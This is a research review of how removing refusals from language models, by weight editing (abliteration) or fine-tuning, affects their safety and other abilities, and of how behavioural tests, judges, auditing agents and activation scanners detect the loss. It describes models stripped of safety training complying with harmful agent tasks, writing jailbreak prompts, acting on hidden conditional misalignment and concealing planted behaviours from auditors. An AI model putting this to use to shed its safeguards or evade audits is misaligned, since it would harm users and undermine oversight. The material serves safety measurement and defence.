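Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for side effects in a task that gives a model no reason to refuse. The test used a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion, and an abliterated version of each. Every week for 18 weeks, each model bet on whether each of 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. All four models read the same analysts' notes and debate, and each answered five times per share per week, for 21,600 decisions in all. The original models never refused. Weekly changes in share prices are nearly unpredictable, so a consistent difference between two models' bets reflects bias rather than skill.

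The abliterated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. The gap appeared both in weeks when the market fell and in weeks when it rose. Both edited models also wrote longer criticisms of their own decisions, with fewer words of doubt. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

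Fafuła argues against the obvious explanation, disinhibition, in which the original model holds something back and the edit releases it. The original models refused nothing in this task, so refusals could not have hidden a more optimistic view. Disinhibition should also have made both models more confident, but one became more confident and the other less. The argument from confidence is weaker because Gemma's average confidence hardly changed, although the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Safety training might also make a model's tone more cautious without making it refuse, and an edit could reduce that caution too. Fafuła accepts that the optimism may be part of a more general positivity.

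A simpler explanation is that refusal ablation also disturbs how a model processes harmless text, and these disturbances could easily differ between Gemma and Qwen.

This study has one author and tests two pairs of models on one task, in Polish. Both edited models come from a single maker, whose exact procedure is not public. The study includes no model with a random edit of the same size, so the optimism might not be specific to removing refusal. Of the three predictions Fafuła registered in advance, only the one about optimism held up as planned. Downloaded models can also differ in more than the intended edit. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template for formatting conversations, which garbled its instructions, so Fafuła had to discard the first run and repeat it.

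### Noticing an inserted concept

Disinhibition better explains a stranger side effect. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a direction representing a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. In control trials, they asked the same question without adding a direction.

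The original Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, detected 10.8% of the insertions and never reported one in a control trial. After refusal ablation, it detected 63.8% and gave false alarms in 7.3% of control trials. The rate at which it both detected an insertion and correctly named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Some of the increase in detection may reflect a greater readiness to say yes, which would also raise false alarms. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate still leaves a gain of 45.7 percentage points.

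The researchers repeated the test with a simpler edit in five models with 8 to 32 billion weights, comparing the models' scores for "Yes" and "No". At the layer and insertion strength that worked best for each model, the gain after subtracting false alarms ranged from 14.6 points in Olmo 3.1 to 58.2 points in Gemma 3. At one fixed strength, the average gain was 32.9 points in Gemma and close to zero in Olmo. Deleting a random direction mostly produced no gain.

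*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial works like a refusal. As another test of this idea, the researchers fine-tuned the original models to prefer answers that affirm internal states over answers that deny them. Most of the models then noticed more insertions, with few extra false alarms. The parts of Gemma that detect an insertion also worked much the same after the edit as before.

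If this is right, the models could already detect some insertions before the edit, but a trained habit of denial kept them from reporting them. The experiment is highly artificial and is not evidence of consciousness. It suggests that removing refusals can change what a model reports about itself, so the edited model's answers about itself are not directly comparable with the original's.

### The ability that refusals hold back

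Refusals hide dangerous knowledge in a similar way. To estimate how much, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, multiplied a measure of willingness by a measure of ability:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy.

The compliance rate is the share of open-ended requests about biological weapons that the model helps with. Accuracy is the model's score on a multiple-choice exam in related biology, whose questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The safety gap is the difference between the refusal-stripped model and the original in compliance rate multiplied by accuracy.

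In the Llama 3 family, accuracy rose from about 55% in the model with one billion weights to about 85% in the one with 405 billion, and removing refusals hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the models without refusals complied with up to 95%. Suppose that compliance rises from 5% to 95% at both sizes. Accuracy times compliance then rises from 0.03 to 0.52 for the small model and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the large one. The original models look equally safe, but the larger one can give far more harmful help once its refusals are removed. The gap between the original and modified models also widened with size in the Qwen2.5 family.

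The measure is crude. Guessing scores 25% on a four-option exam, so a model that knew nothing but always complied would still get 0.25. Choosing the right option is also easier than writing correct instructions, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may overstate what a model can do.

Their own results show that a model can become more willing to answer but less competent at it. Fine-tuning hardly affected scores on the multiple-choice exam, but it typically made the models' written answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 points worse, with smaller losses in larger models. Models with refusal ablation answered about as well as the originals. Neither a count of refusals nor a multiple-choice exam would reveal this difference.

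### Fine-tuning compared with weight editing

Halloran's *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods in the most detail. Halloran removed refusals from six models, once by fine-tuning on data that was 2% harmful and once by editing the weights. Three of the six are reasoning models. The table shows how often each version refused harmful requests and how often its summaries of council meetings contained factual errors.

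| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, fine-tuned | Refusals, edited | Faulty summaries, original | Faulty summaries, fine-tuned | Faulty summaries, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% | 34.0% | 67.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% | 54.7% | 96.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% | 30.7% | 78.0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% | 38.7% | 69.3% | 37.3% |
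| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 91.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, reasoning | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 22.7% | 50.7% | 26.7% |

Fine-tuning removed more refusals in three of the six models and editing removed more in the other three, but fine-tuning did far more damage to the models' other abilities. It made their summaries much less reliable in every model, while editing barely changed reliability on average. Scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 13.4% on average after fine-tuning and by 2.2% after editing.

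The edited models were also better at one harmful task, writing prompts to get past another model's refusals. In Halloran's tests, editing raised the prompts' success rate in all twelve comparisons, while fine-tuning lowered it in six. The reasoning version of Qwen3 still refused 70.6% of harmful requests after the edit, but its prompts' success rate against Llama rose from 67.5% to 77.5%.

Refusal depends heavily on the subject. The original Llama 3.1 refused 98.4% of the general harmful requests, but in a second test it helped with 98.1% of the cyberattack requests, so removing its refusals could hardly increase that rate.

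These results come from one harsh kind of fine-tune. Most of its harmless examples were book passages for the model to continue, and the model trained on the data five times, which may be why Llama's score for following instructions fell from 79.9% to 30.9%. The fine-tune that removed nearly all of Llama 2-Chat's refusals in 2023 left its MMLU score intact. Still, Dombrowski and colleagues, using different data, also found that fine-tuning hurt written answers more than editing did.

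Halloran then fine-tuned the edited models on 243,000 ordinary instruction examples. Some refusals came back in every model, although harmless fine-tuning usually weakens refusals in an unedited model.

Editing can also make a model much worse at other tasks. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) describes an edited model that refused only 7 of 100 test requests but scored 12.3% lower on general tasks on average, and 27.8% lower on a set of hard science questions. The edit had barely changed the model's output on the harmless text used to tune it, so checking that text did not reveal the damage. Truthfulness seems especially likely to suffer. In Halloran's models, the share of wrong answers on TruthfulQA rose by 3.6 points on average after editing. Arditi and colleagues had also found losses, though smaller ones.

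*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) also reports that an edit lowered a model's TruthfulQA score by 7.1 points and changed its other general scores by at most one point. But the same edit made the model's summaries of criminal cases more complete. A judge model flagged 12.3% of the original model's summaries as sanitised, compared with 3.7% of the edited model's, and a manual check found that the original sometimes left out crucial details of the offence.

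### Agents refuse less to begin with

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by sending emails, running code or operating a web browser. An agent that complies with a harmful request carries out the harmful act rather than just explaining how to do it.

Safety training that works in conversation often carries over poorly to agents. In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) tested the model on 28 harmful tasks, such as bribing an official, in a partly simulated environment. The original model refused all 28 in a chat, but when given tools it refused only 7 and completed 18. After refusal ablation, it completed all but 2. Ablation made the agent more dangerous, but the original agent already completed most of the tasks. These counts are rough because some results were based on the agent's own report of success.

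Newer models show the same weakness. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight original models on tasks from *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests to agents. In conversation, the models refused between 73% and nearly 100% of the requests. With tools and an instruction to act, they refused between 10% and 79%. Just showing the models the tools lowered refusals in all eight, even when the prompt told them to answer in ordinary prose. Refusals had to be counted differently in the two settings, which may explain part of the gap.

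A direction computed from conversations still separated harmful from harmless requests to agents, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91, so the models still recognised harm. But when the models had tools, a request had to look more harmful before they refused it. Rodríguez and colleagues also took requests that a model refused both in chat and with tools, and gradually strengthened the ablation. The refusals with tools disappeared first. They treat this result as only suggestive. If it holds, a fine-tune or edit that seems mild in a chat could do more damage in an agent.

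Removing refusals can also reduce a model's skill as an agent. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) tested four original models and their uncensored or abliterated versions on 30 tasks in finding security flaws. The less restricted version of Qwen2.5-Coder succeeded less often than the original (2.0% against 5.3%), and the abliterated Llama could not use the tools properly. Within the Gemma pairs, the two versions also differed on ordinary coding, so the loss of refusals alone does not explain their results on security tasks.

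### Fine-tuning a model to be an agent

Developers often fine-tune a model on harmless examples of web browsing or coding to make it a better agent. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects safety. The table shows the results for web browsing before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
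|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

After fine-tuning, all three agents completed many more harmful tasks, but only Llama refused fewer. The share of harmful tasks that Qwen neither refused nor completed fell from about 82% to about 30%. Qwen had apparently been trying these tasks and failing, and the training made it able to complete more of them. Llama's increase came from both lost reluctance and new skill.

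Lost reluctance is clearer in the coding agents. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 19.9% of harmful coding tasks before fine-tuning and 3.2% after, while the share it completed rose from 50.2% to 77.8%. GPT-4o-mini also completed more harmful tasks, but its refusals fell only slightly, from 40.1% to 37.0%. Hahm and colleagues describe the general pattern as a trade-off between capability and safety, but completing more harmful tasks is evidence of lost reluctance only if the agent could already do those tasks.

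Fine-tuning on harmful data can also misalign models that read both images and text, which developers use to build agents for screens and robots. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained the four-billion-weight Gemma 3 on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then tested it on unrelated questions, and a judge scored its answers for misalignment from 0 to 100. With their standard LoRA settings, the worst of three answers averaged 70.7 on questions with pictures and 41.2 on questions in text alone. With the smallest LoRA, the scores were 39.1 and 1.2, so a text-only test would have detected almost none of the change.

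Pictures may not be inherently riskier, though, because all the training examples contained pictures, and emergent misalignment tends to be strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. The study also provides little evidence about agents, because it tested one small model that answered questions without using tools. Gulati and Raval also report that 10% harmful data was enough to cause severe misalignment, but the score and margin of error they give are identical to those for the smallest LoRA, which suggests a mistake in one of the two results.

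Agents can also do harm that nobody asked for. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer (unrelated to the defence of the same name), uses tasks whose danger becomes clear only from what appears on the screen. The open-weight and flagship models it tested took the harmful action in 71% to 92% of cases without step-by-step reasoning, and in 18% to 52% with it. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, the rate fell to between 1% and 22% for the general-purpose models, but two models built for computer use still took the harmful action in 72% and 51% of cases. Their training for computer use may have weakened their caution, but comparing different models cannot establish that.

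There is little direct evidence on whether removing refusals makes unrequested harm more common. The models that Betley and colleagues trained to comply did not become broadly misaligned in conversation. The agent studies here either compare refusal-stripped models with the originals only on tasks that a user requested, or test for unrequested harm without comparing the model with its original version.

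## Which behavioural tests reveal the loss?

The most direct way to test whether fine-tuning reduced a model's reluctance to cause harm is to send the same prompts to the original and fine-tuned models and compare their answers. Testing only the fine-tuned model is not enough, because original models differ widely in how many unsafe requests they fulfil. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested 56 models on 440 unsafe requests. Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 fulfilled fewer than 10% of them, while eight models, including several from Mistral, fulfilled more than half. The largest Llama 3 model fulfilled 35% as released, so a score of 35% after fine-tuning could reflect a large loss of reluctance or none, depending on the original model's score.

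### Comparing the two models

The harmful requests should cover many kinds of harm, because a fine-tune can weaken refusals much more for some kinds than for others. In the ten older test sets that Xie and colleagues examined, requests about self-harm were less than a third as common as requests about fraud. Their set has ten requests for each of 44 kinds of harm, so no single kind dominates the total, but ten requests are too few to measure a change in any one kind precisely.

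Testers also need harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Without them, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Open-ended prompts that ask for nothing harmful are just as important, since emergent misalignment can leave refusals almost unchanged.

A general exam before and after the fine-tune helps to separate changes in reluctance from changes in ability.

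Tests that compare a model before and after fine-tuning should keep everything except the weights the same. Xie and colleagues found that when prompts left out the special markers of the chat format, Llama 2 and Gemma fulfilled 7 to 30 percentage points more of the unsafe requests, while Llama 3 barely changed. A tester who formatted the prompts correctly for only one of the two models could mistake the resulting difference for an effect of fine-tuning.

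Because both models answer the same prompts, the tester can look at the prompts where they differ. Suppose the original refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and the fine-tuned model refuses 74. If six refusals became compliance and no answers changed the other way, chance would produce such a one-sided split only about 3% of the time. If 15 refusals became compliance and 9 compliant answers became refusals, the totals would be the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 31% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Young used to compare older and newer models.

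### Four public test sets

Researchers often use the same few public sets of prompts. The table shows what four of them are good for.

| Test | Contents | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 harmful requests, sorted by subject and type | Harmful compliance across many subjects | Refusal of harmless requests; how useful a harmful answer is |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests with a graded score | Whether an answer is specific and convincing or just empty | Whether a low score reflects unwillingness or inability |
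| XSTest | 450 requests, some unsafe and others harmless but worded to sound unsafe | A model that reacts to alarming words rather than to harm | How useful a harmful answer is |
| HEx-PHI | 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 prohibited uses | Which prohibited uses a fine-tune affected most | Harmful conduct that plain requests do not bring out |

HEx-PHI is the set that Qi and colleagues used in 2023. None of the four sets measures whether a model causes harm that nobody asked for, or what it does when it has tools. They complement one another, so Young combined three of them with two other sources of harmful requests and added tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding. His result for Gemma depended on which requests he counted.

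A count of fulfilled requests can also miss differences in how harmful the answers are. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a user asks for political insults to use on a relative. Their fine-tuned Llama model replied with a gloomy remark about the economy, and their fine-tuned Mistral model replied with a list of obscenities. The SORRY-Bench judge labelled both answers as fulfilling the request, but a tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic scored Llama's answer 0.04 and Mistral's 0.90.

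### How far to trust the judge

Researchers check an automatic judge against human labels and usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If a judge and a person each call 30% of answers harmful, they would agree 58% of the time by chance (0.3² + 0.7²). If they actually agree 85% of the time, kappa is 0.27/0.42, or about 0.64.

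Xie and colleagues labelled 7,040 answers by hand and used 4,400 of them to compare automated judges. Agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.37 for a search for stock refusal phrases, 0.53 for HarmBench's classifier, and 0.61 for the widely used safety classifier WildGuard. GPT-4o reached 0.79 with a written instruction and no special training. Models with only seven or eight billion weights reached about 0.81 after fine-tuning on the remaining 2,640 labels.

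The fine-tuned judges had an advantage because they had learned from the same people's labels of other answers to the same requests. The phrase search's agreement with the labels was low partly because Xie and colleagues counted every answer without substantial help as a refusal, including nonsense, whereas a phrase search counts nonsense as a failure to refuse.

The simple methods do much better on an easier set of answers. Joad and colleagues compared judges with human labels on answers to XSTest and found a kappa of 0.80 for a phrase search and 0.93 for WildGuard. They used only the answers on which their human labellers agreed, which removes the hardest cases. A judge's kappa on one test is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

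Fine-tuning and editing could make a judge less accurate by changing how a model writes. Young cites a comparison on unmodified models in which a phrase search differed from a GPT-4 judge by 0.2 to 5.5 points. On his own set of original and edited models, the phrase search and WildGuard agreed on average but differed by a mean of 7 points on individual models. He did not check WildGuard against human labels on the edited models, so its error on them is unknown.

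*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much worse result for answers to adversarial prompts, which are requests disguised or altered to get past a model's refusals. People labelled 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT judge had classified as harmful. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, at telling which of these answers were harmful. This test is hard because the sample excluded the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. But a reported rate of harmful compliance is the share of answers that a judge flags, so wrongly flagged answers inflate it. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which adding an apology to an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Fine-tuning often changes how answers begin, so a judge with this weakness could exaggerate its effect.

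A judge built on a safety-trained model may refuse to grade some answers. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the main judge declined to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly in tests where the model had given harmful help. Counting those answers as safe would have lowered the measured success of the attacks by 7 to 9 points for each safeguard. In an extreme case reported by Xie and colleagues, a small Llama judge told to reason before deciding declined so often that its kappa was −0.51.

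Even a good judge has trouble with rare behaviour. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers compared their judge with human labels on 320 answers without telling the labellers which experiment each came from. The judge found 85.1% of the misaligned answers and correctly cleared 98.9% of the others. With those error rates,

measured rate = 0.851 × true rate + 0.011 × (1 − true rate).

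A true rate of 10% would appear as 9.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. A true rate of 1% would appear as 1.9%, and more than half of the flagged answers would be false positives. A model that never misbehaved would still score 1.1%. Interpreting a small rate in the fine-tuned model therefore requires the original model's score on the same test.

Comparisons between models tend to be more reliable than absolute rates. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found kappas of only 0.47 to 0.66 between pairs of automatic safety judges, but averages over many answers generally showed the same trends across judges. A comparison is reliable only if the judge makes similar mistakes on both models.

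### Where to draw the line

Tests for emergent misalignment have another source of error, because researchers choose the cut-offs for the judge's alignment and coherence scores. Nadaf explains that the coherence cut-off is needed because a judge may give garbled text a low alignment score. Without it, the misalignment rate would rise whenever a model became less fluent.

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) scored the same answers in different ways to see how much the method matters. The answers came from a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on legal data. When only scores below 30 counted as misaligned, the misalignment rate was 26.9%. Including scores of exactly 30 raised it to 42.0%, because the judge often gave that round number.

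Averaging over the judge's possible scores removed the problem. If a judge gives a probability of 60% to a score of 30 and 40% to a score of 20, the most likely score is 30 but the weighted average is 26. Averages rarely fall exactly on the cut-off, so the rate was 32.7% under either rule.

Changing the judge also had a large effect. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the newer GPT-5 mini raised another model's misalignment rate from 3.7% to 8.0%, with the same answers and cut-offs. Also including the boundary score raised it to 12.9%.

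The choice of cut-off seems to affect the size of a measured change more than its direction. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) measured one training method's effect on misalignment using five cut-offs between 20 and 40. Misalignment fell in at least 96% of the runs at every cut-off, but the average reduction ranged from 1.6 to 6.7 points.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning on unusual but harmless data would produce misaligned answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) on 5,000 conversations expressing unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture, and separately on 200 correct answers about subjects such as manure. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after the first fine-tuning and 4.5% after the second. Other researchers had reported a similar rate, 4.0%, after training on insecure code. A misalignment rate of a few per cent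 may reflect a real loss of reluctance, but it is not evidence that the training data was malicious. To show that, a tester would need to compare the model with one fine-tuned on unusual but harmless data.

### Chance and small samples

Two fine-tunes with the same data and settings but different random seeds can produce noticeably different safety scores. Fraser and colleagues tested 150 checkpoints of fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fine-tuned on the Dolly dataset for four epochs fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. A researcher who fine-tuned only once with a new defence and once without it could mistake a gap of that size for the defence's benefit.

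Repeated tests of the same model also gave different scores, which generally varied more after fine-tuning. Given the same hateful request twice, one fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user the first time and produced racist remarks the second. Raising the temperature (a setting that controls how random each word choice is) from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but made no clear difference to the Mistral ones.

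When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's commercial service, its harmfulness score fell. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during fine-tuning or when the model answers. If so, the test measures the combined effect of the fine-tuning and the safeguards, and the effect of the fine-tuning alone remains unknown. OpenAI also warned them that their account had generated political campaigning material, almost certainly because of the test, and they dropped ten requests from the later runs.

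Small tests can easily miss a loss altogether. If a model gives harmful answers to a share p of requests, the chance of seeing none in 20 independent requests is (1 − p)²⁰. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result satisfies

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

If a model gives no harmful answers to 20 test prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of harmful answers is still about 14%. If it gives none to the 330 prompts of HEx-PHI, the limit falls to about 0.9%.

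The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble the requests the model will receive in use. Twenty answers to one prompt, or to twenty rewordings of it, provide less information than answers to twenty unrelated prompts. Asking eight questions a hundred times each measures the model's behaviour on those questions precisely but provides little evidence about its behaviour on others. Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same score can differ in which behaviours changed, so reporting a single score loses information even when the test is large.

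### Conduct that appears only in some contexts

More prompts of the same kind may not reveal the loss if the model misbehaves only in particular situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When the models were instructed to answer in a format resembling the code in the training data, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%.

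A model fine-tuned on a mix of harmful and harmless examples can learn to behave badly when a prompt has features that the harmful examples share and the harmless ones lack. The bad behaviour can still spread to subjects the harmful examples don't cover, but only when the prompt contains something that resembles those examples.

Later training on good examples can hide the problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained only on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The model then very rarely gave misaligned answers to the standard questions. Such answers were about ten times as common with the code-like format but were still only 0.41% of responses, so the second fine-tuning had removed most of the misalignment and hidden some of it.

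In the same study, Dubiński and colleagues retested a well-known control from Betley and colleagues, who had found no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained this way also showed none on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompts resembled the teaching requests. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of prompt. In GPT-4o, the effect was tiny, at 0.3%.

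A general test can miss the loss if the model misbehaves only on prompts that resemble the harmful training data. If 1% of prompts resemble that data and the model misbehaves on 22% of those, it misbehaves on about 0.2% of all prompts. A tester who tried 300 random prompts would then see no misbehaviour about half the time. Prompts designed to resemble the training data would reveal the problem much faster, but the tester has to know what the data looked like.

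### Agents that audit a fine-tune

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers has the training data and the model from before and after fine-tuning. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave all three to an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 and asked it to rate the risk of each fine-tune from 0 to 10. The agent could read or summarise the data, question both models, run code and test the models on the harmful requests in HEx-PHI. It could also adapt those requests to fit anything suspicious it noticed in the data.

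Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight harmful and five harmless fine-tunes of OpenAI models, with 20 audits of each. Checks of individual training examples had not caught the harmful fine-tunes, and several of the resulting models looked fairly safe when asked the HEx-PHI questions in plain form. The table shows the share of audits of harmful fine-tunes that the agent flagged at three false positive rates, where a false positive is an audit that flags a harmless fine-tune.

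| What the agent could use | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI alone | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and adapted HEx-PHI | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same plus data summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same plus summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

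With all its tools, the agent flagged 56.2% of the harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 19.4% for the benchmark alone. Asking the models questions without seeing the data was almost useless. The large gain came from combining the data with a benchmark adapted to it, as expected from the work on conditional misalignment.

The 56.2% figure is uncertain because each row rests on only 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes, so a 1% false positive rate means a single false alarm. One more or one fewer can change the detection rate a lot. Removing the ability to run code cut detection from 56.2% to 4.2% at the 1% false positive rate, but hardly changed it at the 5% rate. The 100 audits also covered only five fine-tunes, and customers' real datasets are far more varied.

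Some of the false alarms may have detected a real loss of reluctance. One of the fine-tunes counted as harmless used Alpaca, which weakens refusals in many models. Another, on a language with little training text, produced a model that sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. A third used the insecure code written for teaching, which can cause conditional misalignment in GPT-4.1. Egler and colleagues counted these fine-tunes as harmless because they wanted to catch customers with bad intentions. A tester checking whether a model has lost some of its reluctance would count at least some of them as losses.

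An agent that could only inspect the data and question the models flagged 5.6% of the harmful cases in a single audit. When a second agent reviewed ten such audits of each fine-tune, it flagged 49.4%, with no false alarms.

### How many of the alarms would be right?

A provider also needs to know how often an alarm is correct, which depends on how common harmful fine-tunes are. If they make up a share h of all fine-tunes, the share of alarms that are correct is

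(h × detection rate) / (h × detection rate + (1 − h) × false positive rate).

If 100 of 10,000 fine-tunes (1%) were harmful, then at the rates Egler and colleagues report, the agent would flag about 56 of the harmful ones and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About 36% of its alarms (56 of 155) would be correct, and it would miss 44 harmful fine-tunes. With the benchmark alone, about 16% of the alarms would be correct.

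The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on the assumptions. If 10% of fine-tunes were harmful, 86% of the agent's alarms would be right. If 1% were harmful and the true false positive rate were 5%, which is consistent with one false alarm in 100 audits, only about 10% of alarms would be right, and a provider that blocked every flagged customer would mostly block innocent ones. An alarm is therefore a reason to look more closely.

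### Newer auditing methods

Research in 2026 has mostly tested whether an auditor can work out what a model has learned. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

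The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits by chatting alone with the model. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, another model wrote many varied openings of ordinary text, and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format. Tools that read the model's activations helped less. For the models that were hardest to audit, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over plain chat.

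Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train a model to describe its own fine-tuning. They make hundreds of fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) with known behaviours, then train a single LoRA add-on that makes each one describe what it has learned. The same add-on can be applied to a new fine-tune of that model. It helped an agent succeed in 59% of AuditBench audits, about the same as the best tool Sheshadri and colleagues tested.

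The add-on also detected a problem closer to lost refusals. Shenoy and colleagues made nine models that refused harmful requests in ordinary language but complied with encoded ones. With five guesses per attempt, the add-on identified the hidden compliance in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The add-on's training had included no models of this kind.

Neither study shows how often these methods would raise a false alarm about an ordinary fine-tune, because every model in AuditBench has something to find and the nine models with hidden compliance were all harmful. The add-on wrongly described deliberate underperformance in 15.8% of answers from models that did not underperform on purpose, compared with 33.0% of answers from two comparable models that did.

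*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method for auditors who can query both models but have no training data. The auditor sends both models fixed prompts for a long list of possible tasks and compares their next-word probabilities to find the task in which someone planted biased content. The five most likely words at each position are enough for this first step. The method assumes that the affected task is on the list, so it could miss conduct that depends on a context the auditor left out.

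## Which signals inside the model reveal the loss?

A behavioural test can reveal lost reluctance only if one of its prompts brings out the harmful conduct. Internal signals might catch what such tests miss, because changes to the weights are present whatever prompts the tester chooses. A tester who has the original model can easily detect a change by comparing the two files. But the files also differ after a harmless fine-tune, or after quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. It is harder to tell whether a change weakened the model's reluctance to cause harm, and the internal signals that researchers have tried so far are better at detecting changes than at showing whether they were harmful.

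### A scanner for downloaded models

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes a scanner that checks a model in 10 to 40 seconds without having it write any answers. The scanner runs 16 pairs of similar prompts through the model, such as a question about building a bomb at home and one about building a birdhouse, and records the activations at each prompt's last token. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages gives a direction. The scanner measures how far each activation extends along that direction and calculates

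separation = (harmful mean − harmless mean) / pooled standard deviation.

The pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two groups' variances. If harmful prompts average 6 along the direction, harmless ones average 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1, the separation is 4.

The scanner repeats this at several layers and keeps the largest separation. A model passes if that separation is above 3.5, gets a warning between 2 and 3.5, and counts as critical below 2. This check does not need the original model. A second check compares the model with the original, and fails it if the cosine similarity between their directions is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20%.

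Messenger scanned 14 models with one to nine billion weights: seven instruction-tuned models as released, two base models, two abliterated models and three "uncensored" fine-tunes. The models showed four signatures, and the table gives an example model for each, with the share of 20 harmful requests that model complied with. Of the two originals, Llama 3.1 had a separation of 5.67 and complied with 57% of the requests, and Gemma 2 had a separation of 4.66 and complied with 5%.

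| Signature | Example | Separation | Cosine with original direction | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation collapses | Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 0.69 | No consistent pattern | 75% |
| Collapses and rotates | Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 3.33 | 0.45 on average, 0.30 at lowest | 93% |
| Rotates only | Gemma 2 9B, abliterated | 4.54 | 0.84 on average, 0.70 at lowest | 100% |
| Stays intact | Llama 3.1 8B, uncensored fine-tune | 5.45 | Reported as intact | 97% |

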